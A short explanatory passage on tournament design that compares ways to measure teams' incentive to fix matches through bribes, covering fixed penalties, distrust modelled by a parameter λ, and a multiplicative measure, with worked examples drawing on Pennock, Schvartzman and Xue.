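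The best measure for bribes between unrelated teams depends on what makes the deal difficult. Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue mention penalties, damage to a team's reputation, and the risk that the winner will not pay. If the main obstacle is a fixed expected penalty of, say, £50,000, the teams' joint gain must be worth more than that. For a £1 million title, their combined chance of winning must rise by more than 5 percentage points, however much of its own chance the losing team gives up.

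If the main obstacle is distrust, λ is more useful. Suppose the losing team expects to receive a third of any bribe its opponent promises, and the opponent promises at most the value of its own gain. The deal is worthwhile only if the opponent gains more than three times what the losing team gives up, which corresponds to λ = 2. If the team expects half, λ is 1, and no known rule for large tournaments is safe.

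Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue argue that teams are probably neither completely selfish nor completely selfless, because match-fixing does happen but seems relatively rare. This is weak evidence about λ, since successful deals may stay secret and penalties may deter other deals.

The multiplicative measure fits both cases less well. Raising a pair's chance of winning from 0.001% to 0.01% multiplies it by ten, but for a £1 million title the increase is worth only £90. Raising it from 60% to 90% multiplies it by 1.5 but is worth £300,000.
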